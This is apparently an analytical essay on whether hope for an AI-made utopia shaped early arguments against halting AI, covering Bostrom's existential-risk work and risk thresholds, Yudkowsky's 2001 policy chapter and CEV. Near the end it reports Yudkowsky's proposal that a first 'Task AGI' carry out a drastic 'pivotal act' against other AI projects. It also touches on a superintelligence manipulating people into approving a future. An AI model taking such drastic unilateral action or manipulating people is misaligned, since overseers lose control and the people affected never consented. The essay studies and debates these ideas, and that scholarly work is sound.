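If a good future would horrify us, we need some way to tell it from a bad one. The same difficulty had led Yudkowsky to consider a Last Judge in 2004. He did not think horror was a good sign, because most possible changes make things worse, and he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad arguments.

Our shock at a future may be only weak evidence of whether it is good. Suppose that one in a hundred very different futures is good, and that the good one and 90 of the 99 bad ones would shock us. Then only one of the 91 shocking futures is good, so learning that a future is shocking raises the chance that it is good from 1% to about 1.1%. Comfort is not reliable evidence either. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that eutopia is fragile, and that even a society that seems ideal by common-sense standards might contain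 a moral catastrophe.

People could instead check a strange future for a few things that almost everyone wants. Yudkowsky leaned towards a loud and frightening future "so long as no one dies permanently", and Karnofsky's respondents agreed in opposing hunger, violence and discrimination. These checks would rule out many disasters, but Stephen's new world would pass several of them because it has plenty of food, no lethal violence and no ageing.

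Another test is whether people would approve of the future once they understood it. Franklin might accept much of the modern world after living in it for a few years. Stephen understands what has happened within minutes and still objects. He may feel differently a week later, but the AI would have arranged his life to produce that change. The happy aliens could make humans approve by altering their minds, but that approval would not be evidence. Education also changes minds, so this test depends on separating persuasion from manipulation, which is very hard when the teacher is much cleverer than the student.

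Karnofsky answered that nobody should have to accept a finished utopia. People can try changes gradually, and different groups can make different choices. Someone from three hundred years ago might be horrified by the present, but might have felt all right about it after living through every step. Gradual change gives people time to notice mistakes, though it could also let them get used to a bad future.

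*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* criticises relying on gradual improvement alone, because people might take short-term gains that damage humanity's long-term prospects. It proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards a very good future without fixing the destination in advance. It borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things such as health and freedom of thought that people want whatever their other goals, to work out what such a society would need. Members of a viatopia would not have to recognise the best future from a description, but they would need to recognise their mistakes and be able to reverse them.

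## When does not building AI count as losing something?

Someone can expect a much better future without being able to describe it. That expectation is enough to make giving up AI look like a loss, by an argument with three steps:

1. A future vastly better than the present is possible.
2. Humanity can reach it only with a superintelligence.
3. So if humanity never builds one, it forfeits that future.

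This doesn't yet show that anyone should build a superintelligence, because the attempt might kill everyone. People would have to weigh that risk against the benefits they might lose by not building one.

### How large a risk would be worth taking?

Let U be the value of the very good future, S the value of a world that never builds AI, and X the value of extinction. Let p be the chance that AI goes well, and suppose for simplicity that it leads either to U or to X. The expected value of building it is pU + (1 − p)X, while never building it gives S. Building is better when pU + (1 − p)X is greater than S, which rearranges to:

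p > (S − X) / (U − X)

If extinction is worth 0 and a world without AI is worth 10, the chance of success must exceed these thresholds:

| Value of the very good future | Threshold for building |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

When U is 10, a successful AI leaves the world only as good as it would have been anyway, so building it is never better than not building it. This applies to someone whose only aim is preventive, unless AI would also guard against some other danger. The better the outcome a person hopes for from AI, the lower the chance of success they should accept.

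A failure could also be worse than extinction. If it created suffering on the scale of the torture polises that Yudkowsky feared in 2001, X might be −100, and the threshold for a utopia worth 1,000 would rise from 1% to 10%.

Bostrom (2003) warned in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a world that people today would judge desirable but that had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Such a world is a failure, but anyone estimating p from an attractive description of it would count it as a success.

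### Why waiting differs from giving up

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of going well if people build it now and a 60% chance if they wait, but waiting carries a 10% risk that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. Waiting then gives a 54% chance of a good outcome (90% of 60%), so it is better than building now. If the risk of another catastrophe is 20%, waiting gives a 48% chance and building now is better. The two options are equal when that risk is one in six.

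The value of utopia doesn't affect the choice between building AI now and building it later, because both options end either in the same utopia or in extinction. If utopia is worth 1,000 instead of 20, never building AI is much harder to justify, but there is no extra reason to build it today. This comparison leaves out what people lose during the wait, including the lives of those who die before it ends.

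How much waiting can achieve depends on how likely success already is. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers, *Superintelligence*, argues that we should proceed on the assumption that we will solve the problem of unfriendly AI, and that it would be wrong to let fear of very improbable outcomes delay the benefits. If the chance of success were already 99%, waiting could add at most one percentage point, and even a small risk from other sources would outweigh that gain. The disagreement here is about how likely success is, and people who share the same hopes could be on either side.

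*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also weighs the danger of launching AI against other dangers. Its author was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but called any such estimate very speculative. That is far below the 99% risk of failure that the formula allows when utopia is worth 1,000 and the only alternative is never building AI.

The value of utopia matters again if a halt might never end. Suppose waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% and carries no risk of catastrophe, but has a 20% chance of becoming permanent. For a utopia worth 20, waiting has an expected value of 11.6 and building now has 10. For a utopia worth 1,000, waiting has 482 and building now has 500. So people who place a very high value on utopia have reason to fear a halt that could become permanent, even if they would welcome one that was sure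 to end. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, and writes that a brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban".

### Lost potential as a kind of catastrophe

Bostrom had built the idea of forfeiture into his definition of the worst disasters. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such disasters into four kinds:

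- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a condition with abilities far beyond our own.
- In a shriek, people reach posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

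Giving up AI permanently could be what Bostrom calls a crunch. One of his examples is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, makes its government impossible to overthrow and ends technological progress. He pointed out that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster by his definition.

In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and didn't want it to dominate people's thinking, but he did not dismiss it then or later. In 2015 he told IBTimes UK that it would be a "great tragedy" if nobody ever developed human-level AI. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post about a later interview, he thought it unlikely but possible that people would become so worried about AI that they never built it.

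*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom defined maturity as having close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation would not have to use every technology, as long as it could quickly develop the ones it wanted. People who learned how to build a superintelligence and kept deciding against it might therefore not count as stagnating, although they might still waste most of their potential. Joy's relinquishment would also limit the knowledge, so it fits the definition of stagnation better.

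Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If a permanent ban on AI would certainly cause stagnation, it has no chance of an OK outcome, so under maxipok an AI with even a tiny chance of success would be preferable. This is the same as setting S equal to X in the formula, which reduces the threshold to zero. But it would surely be much better for billions of people to live decent lives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable than for everyone to die soon, and someone applying maxipok to this choice would ignore that difference. Bostrom did not present the rule as absolute, and he wrote that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition.

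The definition has also drawn criticism for what it leaves out. Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style empire as an endurable disaster for humanity, though he said it could be terminal for the people it persecuted. *Endgame Philosophy* draws on Hannah Arendt's account of the concentration camps to argue that totalitarian governments can permanently take away a person's whole political existence. Someone may lose everything in a disaster that humanity recovers from, so it isn't obvious that humanity's lost potential should always count as the graver loss.

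### What would delay cost?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that ten billion people could live around each one. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, he estimated the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

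Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible progress. If we want the greatest total well-being, he argued, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Suppose, for example, that the good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. Losing its first ten million years would remove 1% of its value, the same expected loss as an extra one-percentage-point risk of losing everything. A ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

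Both results follow from the future's potential length, since losing a billion years would be terrible but losing ten of them would matter little. People who care about this future should therefore object strongly to relinquishing AI and hardly at all to a halt for safety, provided that the halt ends and doesn't create greater dangers. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, but the reference entry *Astronomical waste* suggests keeping the phrase for the loss from delay.

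Yet in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, Bostrom wrote that the overall risk seemed lowest if people introduced superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. He expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually if it was feasible, so people would have to survive both technologies if nanotechnology came first.

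Suppose nanotechnology has a 30% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 40% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 70% of 60%, or 42%. But if researchers used the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, that chance would rise to 63%. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore sound only if waiting would not make superintelligence much safer. He asked for great care as well as speed, but did not say how much speed to give up for care.

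Bostrom was willing to slow down nanotechnology. In *Existential Risks* he imagined a laboratory building a machine that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, before anyone had a defence against what others might do with it. He wanted governments to limit its use temporarily and, if persuasion failed, to use force against countries that refused. He favoured early superintelligence because he thought it would reduce many other risks, not because he objected to halts in general.

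### Other routes to a good future

Even if only a superintelligence can bring about the good future, it need not be an AI. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence runs on a computer, in cultured brain tissue or on something else. People might also become superintelligent by uploading their minds, or raise their intelligence by some other means, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2002.

Even a modest chance of reaching utopia without AI greatly raises the threshold for building AI. Suppose that giving up AI leaves a 20% chance of reaching a utopia worth 1,000 and an 80% chance of staying in a world worth 10. Giving up AI is then worth 208, and the threshold for building it rises from 1% to 20.8%. The threshold stays above 20% however valuable utopia is. Someone who would have accepted almost any odds when AI was the only hope should now require AI to be at least as likely to succeed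 as the alternative.

Other routes have dangers too. Bostrom imagined an uploaded person who becomes superintelligent before anyone else and prevents others from following. Enhanced humans might also build a dangerous AI sooner. But if they were wiser as well as cleverer, they might build a safer one, and giving up AI for now would have been only a temporary halt.

Ordinary progress can also raise the threshold for building AI. If medicine and economic growth raised the value of a world without AI from 10 to 100, the threshold for a utopia worth 1,000 would rise from 1% to 10%. In 2026 Bostrom accepted that effective treatments for ageing, which might come without a superintelligence, could justify waiting considerably longer.

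### Who would lose the future?

Most of the people in Bostrom's estimates will never exist if humanity gives up AI, so it is hard to see how they could be worse off. Parents who decide not to have a third child do not usually think they have harmed that child. A total utilitarian would answer that a good life adds value to the world even if nobody would have missed it. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, so most of the astronomical loss does not count.

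In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive today could live long enough to enjoy the good future, reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If some people might live that long, missing it could be an enormous loss to them, and reaching it soon would matter as much as reaching it safely.

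He returned to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. It assumes that people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (S = 40), about 1,400 if the launch succeeds (U = 1,400), and none if it kills everyone (X = 0). The 1,400 figure comes from assuming that people would keep the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if the chance of success is above about 3%, even though the risk of killing everyone could be as high as 97%.

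That figure comes from comparing building AI with never building it. When Bostrom added the option of waiting while researchers made AI safer, a delay was often better if the initial risk was high, but it was usually less than ten years. The total utilitarian he described in 2003 would have accepted a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. The answers differ mainly because of whose lives count. Someone who cares about all possible future people can accept a very long delay, but someone who cares only about people now alive cannot wait longer than those people will live.

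Bostrom did not fully endorse the impatient view. In an online discussion of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless read the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and he called rushing abhorrent in the present circumstances.

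People may care about the future without counting possible lives. In 2013 Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge and for a more just and peaceful society. Extinction would end that project, but people who never built AI could still do science, make art and improve their laws, if more slowly. Adams also valued continuity with the past, which a superintelligence might break by changing things abruptly. His view strongly supports preventing extinction, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a future without AI is a catastrophe.

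### Numbers too large to trust

Very large values can lead to strange conclusions. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> human lives if a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years, and at least 10<sup>52</sup> if minds ran on computers throughout the reachable universe. These numbers can stand for the values of a world without AI and of utopia, with extinction at zero. If the only options were to build AI now or never, building it would then be better even with one chance in a trillion trillion trillion of success, though almost nobody would give up a billion years of human life on those odds.

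One response is that the first estimate should be higher, since people might settle other planets without a superintelligence. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe was 10<sup>34</sup> years of life. Including this possibility makes the odds less absurd, but they remain tiny. Another response is that people should wait and improve the odds. This is correct, but it changes the choice. Bostrom noted that theories that add up value have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances.

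The threshold also changes if each additional good thing is worth less than the one before. Bostrom observed in 2026 that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. He represented this reluctance with a curve from health economics, which raises the chance of success needed in his simplest model from about 3% to about 7%. That is a small increase, but someone more cautious would demand better odds. If a future a thousand times as large were only twice as good, the necessary chance of success would be 50%.

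Bostrom considered this objection in *Astronomical Waste*. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that more wealth soon stops helping. But Bostrom argued that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental abilities, whose value need not diminish as quickly. Nobody has lived such a life, so the size of U remains a guess, and this guess lowers the threshold more than any other.

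### Compared with what?

A world without AI might not stay as it is. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom wrote that people can choose only between risky paths. If the world without AI had a 50% chance of destroying itself soon in some other way, its value would drop from 10 to 5. The threshold for a utopia worth 20 would then fall from 50% to 25%.

He had made a similar point in 2013 by comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket that burns just enough fuel to hover may seem stable, but it will crash when the fuel runs out. The comparison explains why a situation that can last for a while may not be safe, but it doesn't show that a world without AI is running out of anything. Whether it is depends on how dangerous other technologies are and whether people can control them without AI.

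The value of a world without AI depends partly on how AI is stopped. Bostrom warned that worldwide surveillance strong enough to control dangerous technology could itself lead to a permanent and repressive regime. If a ban would fail, the alternative to building AI carefully may be an AI built by somebody less careful, which could be worse than either a carefully built AI or none.

People can also disagree about whether missing a better future is a loss or only a gain they never receive. The distinction makes no difference to the formula, because adding the same amount to U, S and X leaves the threshold unchanged. But many people think it is worse to expose someone to a deadly risk than to withhold a benefit from them. Bostrom compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal. A patient can agree to surgery, but the developers of a superintelligence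 would be risking the lives of about eight billion people, most of whom had never agreed. Someone who objects to that could accept that never building AI would forfeit an enormous good, and still deny that the developers have any right to take the risk for everyone else.

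## Did the hope of utopia decide the early case against halting AI?

People who expect AI to bring utopia have a reason to oppose halting it, but they may also have other reasons. The hope of utopia could have shaped the early debate in three ways. It could have made a world without AI look so bad that even a successful ban would seem a mistake. It could have made a ban look unenforceable, because governments and companies would want the benefits too much to obey. It could also have drawn people into the field who then had little wish to stop it.

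The fullest early case against stopping AI is the policy chapter near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*. In about thirteen pages, Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and Joy's proposal of relinquishment. He published it in 2001, a year or so before he concluded that his own early AI proposals would have been fatal.

### Why relinquishment looked impossible

Yudkowsky argued in this chapter that nobody could bring about a world without AI, not that such a world would be bad. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacks the unity that "we" implies. He argued that if people could all agree not to develop AI, they could more easily agree to end world hunger. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

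He accepted that relinquishment might partly work for other technologies. Opponents of human cloning could succeed by keeping it rare, secretive and expensive, even if a few laboratories abroad carried on. He saw AI and nanotechnology as different because a single developer anywhere would change the world, so a ban would have to stop everyone. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep improving, which would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the policy, then smaller groups and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement".

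A government ban on AI research would also make it more likely that the most advanced project at any time belonged to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about Friendliness. Research would move out of public view, and academics could no longer spread what they had learned about building AI safely. A ban might delay AI by a few years, but he thought this would be worthwhile only if the delay mattered more than who built it first.

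These are serious objections, and none of them depends on AI leading to utopia. But the comparison with nuclear weapons supports them less clearly than Yudkowsky suggested. Governments have not abolished those weapons, but they have kept most countries from acquiring them. So far the most capable AI systems have also come from organisations with huge computing budgets, which are easier to find than someone working in a basement. A ban that eventually failed might still delay AI by decades, and whether that would help depends on what happens during the delay.

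### Computing power and the order of inventions

Yudkowsky expected delay to make the problem worse. He pictured how clever researchers must be to create an AI as a line on a graph, which started far above human ability and fell as computers improved. The best AI projects were peaks below the line, and somebody would create AI when the line touched the highest peak. He saw no reason why faster computers should also make it easier to give an AI good goals, which he thought depended on design and understanding.

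In this view, the first people able to build an AI would be exceptionally skilled and have the best chance of making it Friendly. Later, many less skilled people could build one without knowing how to control it. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible".

More computing power could also allow researchers to breed programs by trial and error instead of designing them. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in this situation, but not a hundred. If each project had a 2% chance of skipping Friendliness, for example, there would be about an 82% chance that none of the ten skipped it, but only about a 13% chance that none of the hundred did.

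The weak point in his argument is the assumption that the people who built AI after a halt would understand it less well than the first able group would have. Less able researchers can use a theory of Friendliness once somebody has worked it out, and he expected to improve his own theory with time and experience. If safety research continued during a halt while computers improved slowly, the later builders might understand AI better. He expected the opposite because he thought a campaign against AI would slow AI research much more than it slowed computing, and would give safety research a bad name.

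He also wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, arguing that success with AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than the reverse. A Friendly AI could work on defences against nanomachines and refuse to design weapons, whereas a safe nanomachine could do nothing about a badly designed AI. The benefit of AI in this argument is protection, which would be as useful to people who wanted to keep the world of 2001 exactly as it was as to people who wanted to live forever.

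### A 95% chance of taking a 90% risk

Yudkowsky used an example to show how people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable can choose badly. They can accept a 20% risk, or try a method that has a 5% chance of removing all risk but leaves them with a 90% risk if it fails. Trying to avoid all risk may feel better, but the total risk is then 85.5% (95% of 90%), more than four times the risk they could have accepted.

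The example does not require a utopia. Even if life after a successful AI were no better than life today, accepting the 20% risk would give humanity an 80% chance of survival, while trying to avoid all risk would give it only 14.5%.

The percentages were illustrations, not estimates of the risk from AI, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 90%. If a failed ban would be less harmful, a ban with a much smaller chance of success would be worth trying:

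| Risk of catastrophe if the ban fails | Chance of success at which a ban equals a certain 20% risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 21% | 5% |

If a failed ban raised the risk only from 20% to 21%, even a ban that was 95% likely to fail would be about as good as no ban. So the impossibility of a perfect ban is not enough reason to reject an imperfect one. Yudkowsky also needed to show that a failed attempt would make things much worse, and for that he relied on his arguments about careless developers and growing computing power.

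His argument also required the risk from a careful project to be fairly low. Elsewhere in the chapter he predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as much programming effort as building the rest of it. He later said that at the time he did not feel the design could fail. His hope for AI could therefore have influenced his case against a ban, even though it was not part of the stated argument, by making success seem more likely than it was.

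### Regulation and the people it would have stopped

Yudkowsky rejected milder controls too. He expected a committee or the US Congress to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to it, and he disliked every proposal he had heard for a compulsory safety feature. All of them demanded something "unbreakable" or "absolute", like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought such rules treated an AI as an enemy to hold down, and that the only lasting protection was an AI that wanted to be Friendly.

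Inspectors could see whether a program had a certain feature, but they would have trouble telling whether its programmers had understood the reason for it or had fooled themselves. He compared this with a law requiring programmers to write code in well-separated parts. Someone who did not grasp the idea would write code that only looked right.

He admitted that a review board could help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But it might do more harm by forcing its mistakes on all the other projects, and he preferred to trust that the cleverest researchers would run the most advanced ones. He also favoured informal pressure from people who understood the subject.

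His own history is a good argument against relying on this, because he was very able and still made proposals that he later judged fatal. A board that understood Friendliness no better than he did might not have noticed the danger, but one that simply demanded proof of safety would have stopped him. He never mentions a better world in his objections to regulation, but he does show great confidence in people like himself.

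### The warning about giant cheesecakes

Yudkowsky (2006) discussed both the hopes and the dangers of AI in a draft chapter, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He chose the title because AI might solve other existential risks, and people who underestimated it might overlook "our best hope of survival". He wrote that "if AI were a pure liability, matters would be simple". As in 2001, the reason given for not avoiding AI was the protection it might offer.

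He also warned against a mistake he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. It runs that a cleverer cook can make a larger cheesecake, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and therefore the future will be full of them. This ignores whether the superintelligence would want to make cheesecakes. LessWrong includes the passage in its reference entry *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*.

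Yudkowsky found the same gap in arguments on both sides, which assume that an AI would choose to do what it could do. One person says that AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it. Another says that AI could develop medicines that save millions of lives, so somebody should. Anyone who opposes a ban because a superintelligence could abolish disease is making the second argument. In the terms of the forfeiture argument, they have estimated how good the future could be but given no reason to think AI would probably lead to it.

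Later in the chapter he compared the designers of AI with the first communists, many of whom were honest, intelligent people who expected workers' lives to improve. He imagined a programmer who builds an AI to put a favourite political system into practice, believing this will bring about utopia. The programmer's warm feelings about the system make the plan sound good. So by 2006 he had noticed that hope of utopia can mislead well-meaning people, although noticing a bias does not make anyone immune to it.

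He still expected restrictions to fail. Governments can control uranium, but the raw materials for AI were already in phones and dishwashers, and people lacked only the knowledge to build a dangerous machine. He also thought that most political movements achieve nothing, and that even successful ones need many people to devote their lives to them.

But his attitude to restrictions had changed. In the plan of 2000, he had told supporters to be ready to fight or evade regulation. Now he said he would not argue for limits on using supercomputers in AI research, but would make no significant effort to fight them if they came close to passing. This is only weak evidence that he was no longer defending every route to AI for the sake of what it might bring. He thought a Friendly AI project would not need supercomputers, so the limits would have hindered only other people.

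### When the benefits became an argument

The benefits of AI appear much more plainly in the institute's answer to Joy, published nine years after the policy chapter. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) begins its section on Friendly AI with Joy's suggestion that the world should regulate and restrict such technologies. The paper argues in reply that AI with the right design could offer "similarly enormous benefits" by helping people eradicate diseases, avert long-term nuclear risks and "live richer, more meaningful lives".

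They added that the prospect of these benefits and the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. For this reason, they wrote, the institute mainly promoted Friendly AI.

The hope therefore supports two arguments. The first is that restricting AI would deprive humanity of something valuable, and the second is that other people's desire for it would defeat the restriction. The second argument supports the authors' conclusion better, because if no treaty can be enforced, trying to make AI safe is sensible even for someone who does not care about the benefits. But if a treaty could be enforced, the authors would have had to weigh richer lives and cured diseases against the danger of human extinction. They described that danger earlier in the paper but did not compare it with the benefits.

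The claim about enforcement also does not depend on wanting a utopia. People who find utopia repellent can still expect governments to break a treaty to get it. Governments would not even have to believe in utopia, because a military or commercial advantage would be enough to tempt them. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2005, when he predicted that voters would oppose limits on systems that were making them better off.

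This temptation is not part of the 2001 argument that relinquishment is impossible, which relies on humanity's disunity and growing computing power. The authors may have included it in 2010 because they had found another reason for a conclusion Yudkowsky had reached long before. They could equally have included it because they were summarising a large subject for newcomers, for whom cures and richer lives are easier to grasp than a graph of falling research difficulty.

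The institute had also become more cautious about its purpose. In 2001 it planned to implement the Singularity directly, but Yudkowsky and colleagues later described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They were sceptical of a treaty restricting AI, but they wanted research into international cooperation and into ways to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

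### Explaining opponents by their psychology

Yudkowsky opened the 2001 policy chapter by describing people who try to stop change entirely. He wrote that they "flinch away" from the idea of a technology and so need to believe that somebody can stop it. He later explained the appeal of relinquishment in the same way, arguing that frightened people run directly away from a threat, even if it kills them, when a slight change of course would be safer. He added that they meddle because they want to feel in control. He predicted that supporters of relinquishment would not plan for failure and would probably not care if they made a dangerous AI more likely.

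He offered no survey or case study to support this, and it does not fit Joy very well, since Joy openly doubted that relinquishment would work in the commercial world. The diagnosis may be true of some opponents, but a frightened person could still make a sound argument for relinquishment.

The same kind of explanation fits Yudkowsky at least as well. He had loved technology since childhood, had founded an institute to build a superhuman AI, and expected it to give everyone endless life. Someone like that has a strong motive to believe that nobody can stop AI, because building it then looks responsible instead of reckless. He also concluded in his chapter that the most effective thing others could do was support Friendly AI, independently or through the Singularity Institute. But he gave a practical reason, which was that supporting a good project helps from the start, while a ban achieves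 nothing until a movement has enough political power to pass it.

When an author has a motive for believing something, readers have a reason to check whether the author has been stricter with one side than the other, though the motive is not evidence that the belief is false. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no possible means of achieving relinquishment and called it "implausible to the point of impossibility". In the 2006 draft, he complained about people who declare Friendly AI impossible. He argued that calling something impossible rules out every method anyone will ever think of, and that people should examine a problem closely before doing that, especially when a great deal depends on it.

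He had been less patient with relinquishment. He could answer that the two tasks differ, since one successful team is enough to create a Friendly AI, while one defector is enough to defeat a ban. That is a good reason to think a ban would be harder to maintain, but it doesn't justify spending years on one problem and dismissing the other in about two pages. His hopes may help explain the difference in effort.

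AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a similar imbalance among people who feared extinction from AI. It reports the impression that they had historically dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI down, although many liked not speeding it up. In its joking summary of the debate, some people propose to prevent disaster by designing "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness". Others suggest trying to stop the dangerous AI only after the first group has worked on the design for a decade and a half and given up because it is hard.

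This is one person's recollection, and the joke exaggerates. But if the recollection is roughly right, the hope of utopia may have influenced which problem people chose to work on more than it influenced their arguments. A group that gathers to build a perfectly benevolent AI will attract programmers and philosophers, and few people who know how to negotiate or enforce a treaty. Its members may then sincerely believe safety research is more promising, partly because none of them has worked on halting AI.

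### Gebru and Torres on utopian ideologies

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the much broader charge that a group of utopian ideologies drives the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds do. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven of them, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the promise of a future paradise helps AI developers excuse the harm they do to people now.

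Their evidence is mainly historical. They point to people who belonged to several of the movements, wealthy supporters who funded both the ideas and the AI companies, and developers' public promises of enormous benefits from AGI. The Singularity Institute fits part of this account, since Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity before he came to fear it, and DeepMind's Legg was among his readers.

The hope of utopia could have reached the people who build AI through shared members and funders, but that does not show that it decided what those people did. It has also led people to support different policies. Joy shared much of it and still proposed relinquishment. Bostrom thought it could justify a very long delay for a small gain in safety, and Yudkowsky still held it in 2002, when he stopped preparing to write his AI.

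A company may also build AGI because it expects to sell it, and a government because it fears that an enemy will have it first. These motives would probably keep large projects going today even if nobody working on them believed in utopia. But they explain less about the years around 2000, when there was little money in the idea and Yudkowsky's institute was a small nonprofit. Gebru and Torres's account is therefore more convincing about why some of the first people came to the field than about why the industry continues.

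### Would a successful ban have been acceptable?

The written arguments do not cover the case that would best separate hope from the other reasons, which is a permanent ban on AI that works everywhere and increases no other danger. If Yudkowsky had believed in 2001 that such a ban was possible, the arguments about careless developers, computing power and nanotechnology would no longer have applied, and the loss of a better world would have been the only reason left to oppose it. He did not discuss this case in the policy chapter because he considered such a ban impossible.

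His other writings give conflicting hints. In his plan of 2000, he counted the destruction of all intelligent life as failure because it would permanently prevent the Singularity, so he would probably then have regarded a successful ban as a terrible loss. By 2004 he was willing to accept having no AI at all if coherent extrapolated volition showed that humanity wanted this. But that would have been humanity's considered choice, and a superintelligence would have had to exist first to discover it.

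The texts contain even less evidence about everyone else's motives. Most donors, volunteers and mailing-list readers left no account of why they supported the institute, and those who did may not have known which of their reasons mattered most. People who avoided the subject because they disliked its promises left no record in these texts.

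## Can someone keep this hope and still want AI development stopped?

Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment in 2001 but was calling for a worldwide halt by 2023. He still says he hopes for a future with minds greater than human ones. He could keep this hope while calling for a halt because he had distinguished the future he wanted from the first AI that anyone should build.

### A goal for the second AI

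In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the first thing a Friendly AI should do. By about 2016 he wanted it to come later. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page he wrote for the technical explainer website Arbital, he recommended CEV only to people who were extremely confident that they could give an AI a complicated goal. He thought it might suit a project's second AI. He wanted the first to be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job instead of pursuing an open-ended goal. The job would be a "pivotal act", drastic enough to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects.

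An AI running CEV would act on its own and without limit, so a mistake would be harder to contain. Even a phrase like "knew more" depends on judgements about what matters, so the builders might first need to build an AI that could learn what people mean by their instructions, and then explain CEV to it. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would get all this right in their first smarter-than-human machine.

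CEV could still be useful while it was postponed, because people who disagree about the future could agree in advance to use it once the danger had passed. Yudkowsky compared them to two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and both would dislike using a figure halfway between, but they might agree on an AI that weighs the evidence properly. He noted that such agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer.

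He also returned to the problem of a cruel majority, which he had left mostly to the Last Judge in 2004. He now suggested that the AI should extrapolate the wishes of everyone who had contributed to the project, and use the result to approve or reject what humanity as a whole would want. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the procedure, leaving out whatever in people's wills would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. After a second rejection, it would shut down. These checks would protect a kind minority only if its members had built the AI.

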